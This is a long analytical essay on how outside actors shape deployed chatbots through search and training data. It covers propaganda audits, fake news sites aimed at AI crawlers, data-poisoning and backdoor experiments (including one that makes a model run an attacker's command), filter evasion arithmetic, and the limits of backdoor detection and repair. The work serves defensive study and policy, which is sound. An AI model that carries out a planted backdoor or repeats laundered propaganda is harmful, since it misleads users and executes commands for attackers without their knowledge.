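An auditor with full access still needs a description of how the model should behave. A published specification provides one, and the auditor can then identify a breach without proving anyone's intentions. If xAI had published a rule that Grok must not defer to its owner's opinions, Grok 4's searches would have broken it, whatever caused them. The mine-owning chief executive would have to either write the preference into the specification, where critics could see it, or leave it out and give an auditor a clear breach to report.

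OpenAI's Model Spec is one such document. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), published on 29 October, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It removed much of the detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

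That may produce better behaviour, but general values are harder to audit than specific rules. If the model must describe disputed territory as disputed, an auditor can run ten briefings and check whether it does. But two auditors could easily disagree about whether the same briefings show enough "care". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries more generally that people are discussing how to verify companies' safety claims before companies have made structured, standardised claims that anyone could verify.

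When the audited company writes the specification, it also chooses what to leave out and can revise the text after an embarrassing finding. It can openly include its own bias, and a model that follows the text will pass the audit. China's content rules have the same weakness as a baseline, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square complies with them.

Financial auditors avoid part of this problem by checking a company's accounts against standards that the company did not write. Outside bodies could set a few similar rules for AI models. One could be that a model must not favour its developer, its developer's owners or any government on a subject in which they have an interest, unless the developer publishes the exception. Developers could write the rest of the specification themselves. For the border district, the ministry could put a rule about disputed territory into its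 contract, but someone else should run the ten briefings.

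## Does outside influence reach deployed models, and by which route?

An auditor could use the ten border briefings to show that the ministry's tool favours the foreign state, but would need other evidence to show how the slant got in. Much of the argument about accountability depends on the route, because slant from training implicates the developer and its data suppliers, while slant from retrieval implicates whoever runs the search. So far, researchers have much better evidence about influence through search than through training.

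### What audits of chatbots have found

The most studied campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of items. It mostly translates and reposts material from other pro-Kremlin sources. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's claims. NewsGuard reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of 450 answers, and took this as a sign of LLM grooming. An earlier NewsGuard audit, described in Lawfare, had found a similar rate (31.75%) for a different Russian operation, which ran fake American local papers such as the "Boston Times".

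*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in Harvard's Misinformation Review in October 2025, criticises the 33% figure because NewsGuard had not released all its questions or its scoring rules, and had counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025, the researchers ran their own test, putting 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

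For the ISD audit of October 2025, Maristany de las Casas asked four chatbots about five topics in the war in Ukraine, in five languages, with a neutral, a biased and a "malicious" version of each question. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited at least one source attributed to the Russian state. The audit counted these answers regardless of what they said about the source. Only two of the links led to the Pravda network.

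Demos ran the largest test, using material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. It collected 3,000 answers, an average of 12 per model for each claim, but some of the models were not the versions the public uses. Miller (2026) writes in *AI Manipulation* that the 16.6% of answers that endorsed the group's material or treated it as legitimate "fulfilled the operation's objective".

The most recent of these audits is also the most reassuring. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions in July 2026 about false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

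| Audit | Answers | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | Repeating a claim from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Harvard's Misinformation Review, April 2025 | 416 | Supporting a false claim | 5% |
| Same answers | 416 | Linking to a Pravda site | 8% |
| ISD, October 2025 | 300 | Citing any Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Demos, 2026 | 3,000 | Fulfilling the operation's aim | 16.6% |
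| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 180 | Failing to debunk a claim fully | About 25% |

### Why the rates differ

A large part of the difference comes from the questions. In the Harvard study, three of the 13 prompts were about well-known false claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to Pravda. All 34 links came from the other ten prompts, which were narrower and included five from NewsGuard. Using only those ten would have raised the study's rate from 8% to 11%. Phrasing also matters. In the ISD audit, neutral questions produced Russian state-attributed sources 11% of the time, biased ones 18% and malicious ones 24%. One malicious prompt was written as a journalist's request for a list of war crimes committed by Ukrainians.

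Ministry officials would mostly ask neutral questions, which is in their favour, but the questions would be about a small district that few foreign reporters visit.

The scoring matters just as much, because citing a propaganda site and repeating its claims are different failures. Copilot supplied almost all the Pravda links in the Harvard study, while Gemini supported false claims most often (13.5% of its answers). Only four of the 34 answers with a Pravda link used it to support a false claim, so at least 17 of the 21 false answers did not rely on one. The chatbots may have got those claims from other websites or from training, or made them up.

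Mixed answers are particularly hard to score. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI credited the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it, and added six paragraphs down that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunk, though a more lenient scorer might have.

Some of the variation is due to chance. When the Harvard researchers repeated a prompt, Gemini's verdict on the false claim changed in 17% of comparisons on average, against 3–4% for the other three chatbots. An audit that uses each prompt only once can therefore be fairly inaccurate. NewsGuard's figure fell from 33% in 2025 to about 25% in 2026, but this is not evidence that chatbots have improved, because the questions and scoring both changed.

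All of these audits would probably miss the contractor. They check for false claims or sources already known to be propaganda, and the contractor's website contains neither, so a chatbot could absorb all of its content and still get a perfect score.

### What search brings in

A link to a recent propaganda article is good evidence that a chatbot found the article through search. Such links make it well established that deployed chatbots retrieve state propaganda, but it is less clear how often this changes what they say. In NPR's test, answers from Anthropic's Claude included state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled the model, or the harder questions may have had worse sources.

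Chatbots are not obviously worse than ordinary search engines. NPR found that they cited state-aligned sites about as often as search results did and were less likely than a first page of links to leave a false claim unchallenged. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's debunked most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's debunked fewer than half. Since both companies search the same public web, a good part of the difference must come from how each selects and uses pages.

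Blocking a few famous outlets would only partly solve this. Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT answered questions in Italian, Spanish and German by citing an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. The Demos researchers counted 437 different links to the Foundation to Battle Injustice's material across a cluster of sites. They call this "synthetic laundering" because it makes one source look like many. They also found that 98% of the operation's pages they audited placed no limit on how much text AI crawlers could take.

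### Data gaps or grooming?

A chatbot may cite a Pravda site because someone manipulated it or because it had nothing better to cite. When a topic has few reliable pages, which researchers call a data void, a search returns whatever exists. The Harvard researchers reasoned that successful grooming would make Pravda links appear in answers to all kinds of questions, while data voids would produce them only on obscure ones. They found the pattern expected from data voids and concluded that gaps in reliable information were the more likely cause. They recommend putting warnings on searches that hit a gap and passing those warnings on to chatbots. They also want search companies to work with news organisations to fill the gaps in advance.

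This is persuasive about the Pravda network but less so about grooming in general, because a campaign can succeed by filling a gap in coverage. The researchers acknowledge the possibility but reply that Pravda does not seem to pick neglected topics, since it reposts pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Their results suggest that volume alone does not push good reporting out of an answer, but they don't show what would happen if someone chose a neglected topic on purpose.

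The contractor did this. If foreign newspapers have published a dozen articles about the border district in ten years, 300 new ones could make up most of the search results. A working paper by Morgan Wack, described by NPR, similarly found more inaccurate answers on subjects with many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

The distinction matters less for assigning responsibility than for judging Russia's skill. In both cases, the company running the search let its product answer confidently from thin material when it could have warned the user. But the remedies differ. Blocking the contractor's site deals with this campaign but leaves the gap open for the next one. Filling that gap would require someone to pay for better reporting from the district.

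### Fake local papers in an American election

*The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, October 2026) reported that a coordinated network of fake local news sites across 14 US states was aimed at AI crawlers and chatbots. NPR then tested whether chatbots used such sites. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) described 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight had identified. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a Democrat running for the House of Representatives in Michigan.

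The evidence of intent is strong. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), a summary of NPR's findings, someone set up all the sites on 15 September and registered all but one of them within eight minutes. The sites explicitly allow a long list of AI crawlers, and many of their articles are written as questions and answers. Each site has a plain-text index of its articles called llms.txt, which most websites lack. NPR could not find out who runs the sites. The Democratic Party's House campaign committee denied involvement, as did one of the candidates.

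The evidence that the network affects chatbots' answers is less consistent. NPR asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's search engine 37 questions on 22 and 23 October. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers and Gemini in none, though Gemini declined to answer seven questions. ChatGPT cited the network every time NPR asked about five city council candidates in Michigan, who are the kind of people a data void would affect most.

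The sites almost certainly reached ChatGPT through search, since they were barely five weeks old and ChatGPT linked to them directly. NPR's test doesn't show that any model learned from them, though researchers told Johnson that the sites were designed to "train" chatbots, and their owner may hope for that too.

It is harder to tell whether the sites changed the answers. ChatGPT listed McCann first for voters concerned about affordability, described McCann's plan as the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Beacon. After OpenAI had replied to NPR's questions, NPR repeated one query five times. All five answers included the Beacon, but only some still described McCann's plan that way. Nobody ran the query with the Beacon removed from the search results, and McCann may in fact have had the most detailed plan. Nobody measured whether the answers changed any votes, either.

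Google's experience shows that a search operator can limit the reach of these sites. In early October at least one of them was on Google's first page of results, above Ballotpedia, an established election guide. Google said that it detected a policy violation and acted, and the sites did not appear on its first page in NPR's test later that month. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can "make their own judgements". That is a fair reason to cite an openly partisan website, but it is a poor defence of citing an advertisement that looks like a newspaper.

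### What is in the training archives

Evidence about training has to come from sources other than live chatbots, such as the web archive Common Crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab in April 2026, reports that the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The later figure is still only about 0.002% of the pages in one typical monthly crawl.

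DFRLab tested whether archived propaganda had reached Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that was pre-trained but not fine-tuned. The researchers gave it the first sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest. It completed a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model also reproduced a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about an Iraq War documentary.

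DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of the nearly 10,000 pages Common Crawl had archived from "Reliable Russian News", part of the long-running Russian operation Doppelgänger. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording. The model also failed to reproduce articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, because their pages load the text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run. The archived copies DFRLab checked contained no article text.

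So state media text is present in training archives, and some of it has reached the weights of at least one widely used model. This has not yet been shown for the Pravda network. The Llama model's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles, and DFRLab had no newer base model of that size to test. RT is also an odd example of outside influence. It publishes openly for human readers, and other websites copy its articles, so the text may have reached Meta by several routes.

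DFRLab predicts that the Pravda articles in Common Crawl "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". The test does not support that much confidence. Reciting an RT article from its opening line shows that a model has memorized the article, but not that the article changed the model's answers about Ukraine. Testing for that change would require asking the model about Ukraine, preferably after fine-tuning, and comparing its answers with those of a model that had never trained on the article.

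### Does training on such text change the answers?

The best evidence so far is a *Nature* study by researchers at institutions including the University of Oregon and Purdue. NPR reports that models answered more positively about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. State control of the press is a plausible explanation, because it shapes most of the text available in those languages. But people writing in Chinese and English differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

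As part of the same project, the researchers further trained an open-weight model on media coordinated by the Chinese state, and its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. This makes the training route credible and is close to the comparison the border case needs, since it shows one model before and after training on state media. However, the researchers fed the text straight to the model. Articles on a contractor's website would have to get past the developer's filters and affect the model despite trillions of other words, and the effect would have to last through later fine-tuning.

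Wack told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers about false claims once the articles enter their training data. If a modest number of fact-checks can do that, a similar number of slanted articles might make answers less accurate, at least on a subject with little other coverage.

Developers have shown that training on documents can change a model's behaviour as well as its opinions. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on documents about the company's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well. Both kinds of text reduced misbehaviour. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas also cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas.

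An outsider who published similar documents could not count on similar results. Anthropic chose the documents, decided how much of the training they would make up, and could test the model and try again, while someone who posts an essay about how AIs ought to treat a certain country controls none of this. Even with that control, when Anthropic trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test scores improved but its results on separate audits did not. The same limit could also hinder an outsider, who needs a few articles to affect answers to questions nobody has written yet.

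A small number of training documents can sometimes be enough to plant a backdoor, as 250 did in one experiment. But making a model react to a rare trigger is different from changing what it tells every official who asks about a border. Researchers have not shown that a real campaign has changed a commercial model's ordinary answers through training.

### An experiment that would separate the routes

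A developer or a well-funded university could test both routes at once. It would train two versions of a model that differ only in whether the training data includes the 300 pages, and fine-tune both in the usual way. Each version would then answer the same questions about the district twice, once with a frozen copy of the web that includes the pages and once with a frozen copy that leaves them out. The copies are frozen because live search results change from day to day.

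The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of briefings that favour the foreign state:

| | Pages missing from search | Pages available to search |
|---|---|---|
| Pages missing from training | 5% | 35% |
| Pages included in training | 10% | 42% |

Here training alone adds 5 percentage points and search alone adds 30. Together they add 37, 2 more than the sum, perhaps because a model trained on the articles is slightly more likely to rely on them when it finds them again in a search. With these figures, most of the responsibility would fall on whoever runs the search. If training alone had added 30 points, changing the search sources would leave most of the slant in place, and the developer would have to explain its training data.

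Two models can differ by a few points from randomness in training alone, so the researchers would need several pairs of models before they believed a 5-point effect. They should repeat the test with 3,000 and 30,000 pages, since 300 may have no effect. The scorers should not know which model wrote which briefing, and they should record citations, false statements and one-sided emphasis separately. Questions about a different border would show whether the articles had changed the model more widely.

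Cost is the main obstacle to retraining a leading model without a suspicious website. Developers could afford to do this with a smaller model, though it might be easier or harder to sway than the one the ministry uses. They often train small models anyway to try out new data, and could leave the website out of one of those runs.

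## Can poisoning be detected, traced and repaired?

Training a model without a particular website is a good way to test that website's influence, but a developer would do this only if it already suspected the website. Developers usually start with less evidence, perhaps a complaint about some odd answers. A duty to prevent or repair poisoning is fair only if developers can act usefully on such evidence, and enforceable only if somebody can later prove that they failed to.

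### How little poison is enough

Much of the concern that poisoning takes little effort comes from an experiment by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

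If an attacker needs only a small, fixed number of poisoned documents, a bigger dataset gives the attacker more places to hide them. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

But nothing else in the training data teaches a model how to respond to that phrase, whereas the contractor's articles would compete with everything else the model reads about the border. Anthropic itself limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

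Two experiments from 2026 tested this, with opposite results. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made a model run an outsider's command on the user's computer. The backdoor survived three later stages of clean training. When the trigger was present, the largest model (4 billion weights) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest. The attack took about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a test with a different trigger, cutting the number to 2,500 reduced the success rate from 20% to 1.4%.

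Planted opinions seem to be much less durable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted short texts that promoted one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When these made up 0.1% of the training text, their largest model (1.3 billion weights) favoured the promoted brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning shrank that gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The effect on that model disappeared when the planted texts had no question-and-answer labels, which makes them more like the contractor's articles. Larger models kept less of the planted opinion, although they kept more of the planted command in Hu and colleagues' study.

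Graf and colleagues' smallest dose, 0.001%, came to about 520,000 tokens for the largest model, roughly the length of 300 long web pages. It left a shift of 2.3 points after fine-tuning. In a dataset of ten trillion tokens, the same pages would make up a share almost 200 times smaller, and nobody has established whether a planted opinion depends on the number of pages or on their share of the data. In the 300-page case, slanted briefings rise from at most one in ten to six in ten, which is therefore a much larger shift than one would expect from these experiments.

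Even for backdoors, the fixed-number rule has exceptions. Souly and colleagues found that a hundred times more clean fine-tuning data made little difference, but *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that clean data can strengthen a planted habit or, when there are only about 500 poisoned examples, weaken it. By contrast, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) that a model's overall quality falls as the poisoned share of its training data rises, so a few hundred documents among trillions of tokens would barely affect it.

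### What a filter can catch

Banerjee and Aarne calculate how good a data filter would have to be. They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each (287,500 tokens in total) are still enough for a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, one in a thousand gets through, so the attacker has to plant 250,000 documents. These contain about 287 million tokens, only 0.00029% of the training data. If the filter catches 99%, 25,000 documents would be enough.

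Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let too much through. On the same figures, though, a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned articles forces an attacker to produce a thousand times as many to get the same number through. On average, fewer than one of the contractor's 300 articles would get past it. Of the roughly 40,000 Pravda articles that DFRLab found in Common Crawl, about 40 would get through, or 400 if the filter caught 99%.

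The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The 250-document result holds for a model almost 400 times larger than any in the experiment.
- Each document has the same independent chance of getting through. In practice, similar documents tend to pass or fail together, and an attacker can practise on the filters that some developers publish.
- The average document has 1,150 tokens. Souly and colleagues give 1,680, which raises the total to 420 million tokens but leaves the number of documents unchanged.
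- The filter never removes good text by mistake.

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that the last assumption is unrealistic. The table shows what happens to the 100 trillion tokens without it.

| Good text removed by mistake | Good tokens lost | Good tokens lost for each poisoned token caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 billion | 35 |
| 0.1% | 100 billion | 350 |
| 1% | 1 trillion | 3,500 |

A developer could probably tolerate losing a random 1% of its data, but a propaganda filter mostly makes mistakes on pages that resemble propaganda. On the border dispute, it might remove the local history society's pages along with the contractor's and leave the model with almost nothing from the district. Human reviewers could restore good pages, but at a 0.1% error rate they would have to read about 350 good tokens for every poisoned one.

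There is also no evidence that any filter catches 99.9% of well-written, lawful articles. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment on fine-tuning data in which an AI judge had been told exactly how the attack worked and still failed to remove the poisoned examples. Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the training text, which removed planted gibberish but left about two-thirds of planted claims intact.

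### Testing the finished model

TrojAI, an American intelligence programme, spent several years looking for ways to detect backdoors in finished models. Its teams received collections of clean and tampered models and had to tell them apart.

Reese and colleagues describe two main detection methods in the programme's final report. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast but works less well on large models, where the traces of tampering become too faint. The other works backwards from the model to reconstruct the trigger. It was arguably more successful, but it needs much more computing power, and a large language model has an enormous number of possible triggers.

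The best detectors did very well on the tests they were built for, but a perfect score on one test is poor evidence of how a detector will do on the next attack. In one round with language models, four teams' detectors separated clean from tampered models perfectly. When the evaluators tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the worst of the four did about as well as a coin toss. Weaker backdoors had made little difference to detection in an earlier round, with models that answered questions about a text. Unreliable backdoors still matter because an attacker who has many chances may be content with one that only works sometimes.

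Clean models also produced false positives. If most cows in a model's training images stand on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger. A positive result therefore does not prove that anyone attacked the model. The programme also left out models with more than about seven billion weights, so it did not cover the leading commercial ones.

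Testing only a model's outputs misses some planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never ran the command without the trigger, so a ministry could test such a model for weeks and find nothing wrong.

Defenders have some advantages against secret loyalties. Auditors can test for each likely beneficiary, because relatively few people and governments have both a motive to plant a loyalty and access to a leading developer's systems. They may also be able to reproduce the suspected attack on their own model to learn what traces it leaves. Once investigators identify the person responsible, the company can remove that person's access, whereas a model that picked up bad goals by accident may do so again in the next training run.

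These advantages depend on companies limiting access and keeping logs. They help less against the contractor because it needs no access, and exposing it would not stop the foreign state from hiring another firm.

### From a slanted answer to a sponsor

Tracing a campaign takes three steps, and different parties hold the evidence for each.

| Step | Useful evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| From behaviour to data | Training text, filter logs, saved versions of the model, comparison runs | Developer |
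| From data to publisher | Web address, collection date, domain registration, hosting account | Developer, archive, domain registrar, hosting company |
| From publisher to sponsor | Contract, payments, messages | Contractor, its client, banks, perhaps an intelligence service |

The first step is technically the hardest, because the weights contain little indication of which examples caused a bias. Searching the data is easier if the developer knows what behaviour it wants to explain. It might find 5,000 pages that mention the border district and notice that 300 come from one company. That makes the company a suspect, but the developer can show that those 300 pages caused the slant only by comparing the model with one trained without them. An outside auditor who repeats the original training run with the same data may still get a slightly different model, because training is partly random.

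Identifying the publisher is easy if the contractor owns the site, and the publisher's name may already be in the provenance record. It is harder if someone posts the material as comments on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues estimated that about 0.13% of pages in a typical crawl could carry a planted comment into training data. The web address of such a page leads to an innocent site owner, and perhaps only the owner or the company that runs the comment system can identify the account that posted the comment.

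The last step needs evidence of a relationship, such as a payment. An intelligence service may have that evidence but be unwilling to show it to a court, because doing so could reveal how the service got it. Writing style and political sympathies are weak evidence, since the local history society may sincerely agree with the foreign state.

Each step in tracing a poisoning adds doubt. Suppose investigators are 80% sure that the pages caused the slant, 90% sure who published them, and 50% sure who paid. If each figure assumes that the earlier conclusions are right, they can be only 36% sure of all three.

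Few decisions require a full account of the poisoning. The developer can correct the slant before it knows the cause, and it can warn other developers about the website without knowing who paid for it. Only sanctions or a diplomatic protest require evidence against the sponsor. A developer should therefore not be able to delay a repair on the grounds that nobody has proved a foreign state was involved.

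### Three ways to repair a model

The most thorough repair is to remove the pages and train the model again. Developers save versions of a model during training, but going back to the last one from before the first bad page rarely helps with web data. If the 300 pages are scattered randomly through the training run, the first will appear on average about 0.3% of the way in, so the developer would have to repeat almost all of the training. The bribed rater's influence is much easier to undo, because ratings come late. The developer can return to the version from before that stage, discard the rater's work and repeat only the fine-tuning.

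Further training costs far less than starting again, but its results vary. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues had planted. More training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that Souly and colleagues had planted to make a model switch from English to German. Hu and colleagues' backdoor remained after the whole process. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which training a model against its bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise the trigger better, which hid the behaviour without removing it.

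TrojAI's repair methods had similar limits. One greatly reduced the success rate of attacks on image classifiers, to 7%, while the models kept 96% accuracy on clean images. But Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal.

Banerjee and Aarne warn that further training can suppress obvious political bias but leave subtler patterns. After such training, the model might call the district disputed in all ten test briefings but still quote only one side's treaties. The developer should therefore test the repair with new questions, preferably written by people who did not design the training.

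Withdrawing the model is the quickest option if the developer runs it on its own servers. The developer could offer customers the previous version, which called the district disputed in nine briefings out of ten, or stop the new one from answering questions about the border. Neither works for copies people have already downloaded. Withdrawal also interrupts customers who never ask about the district, so it is easier to justify for a dangerous backdoor than for one slanted topic.

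In the 300-page case, a sensible order would be for the developer to warn customers and restrict the topic at once, then try further training, and then leave the pages out when it trains its next model. Retraining immediately would make sense only if the slant kept returning or affected many subjects. None of these steps would correct the briefings the ministry has already used, so its staff would have to find and recheck them.

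### Who bears the doubt in court

Suppose the ministry sues the developer and the law allows claims for this kind of loss. The ministry can show that the briefings were slanted, but it may be unable to show what caused the slant or whether a careful developer would have caught it. The outcome then depends largely on which side has the burden of proof on those two questions.

Under a fault rule, the ministry bears the risk of poisoning that no reasonable check would have found. Strict liability moves that risk to the developer, though the ministry would still have to show that the slant came from the model. Under a third rule, the developer is liable only if it was careless, but if it failed to keep proper records, the court presumes that those records would have supported the ministry's case.

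In ten hypothetical lawsuits, outside material did slant the developer's model. The developer was careless in six cases and careful in four. Half the developers in each group kept good records, and without records nobody can prove how a developer acted.

| Rule | Claimants who win | Careless developers who escape | Careful developers who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Strict liability | 10 | 0 | 4 |
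| Fault, with a presumption against missing records | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Under the fault rule, a careless developer benefits from keeping no records. The presumption reverses this, and the two careful developers who pay could have protected themselves by keeping records. Someone who thinks developers should pay for all harm from their models, even when they were careful, will not count the four payments under strict liability as mistakes. But strict liability gives developers less reason to keep evidence of their care, because that evidence would not help them in court.

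The Product Liability Directive already has a similar presumption against manufacturers that refuse to disclose evidence, though it gives the ministry no claim. A rule for poisoning would also have to specify what evidence developers must keep, and cover those that never kept it. A reasonable minimum would be the source and date of each page, the filter's decisions, the main saved versions of the model and the results of tests before release. A complete log of every training step would be too much, since Banerjee and Aarne expect the storage to become a major bottleneck.

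Developers should be able to rebut the presumption. If a developer lacks some filter logs but can show that a comparison model trained without the 300 pages has the same slant, the court should accept that the pages did not cause it.
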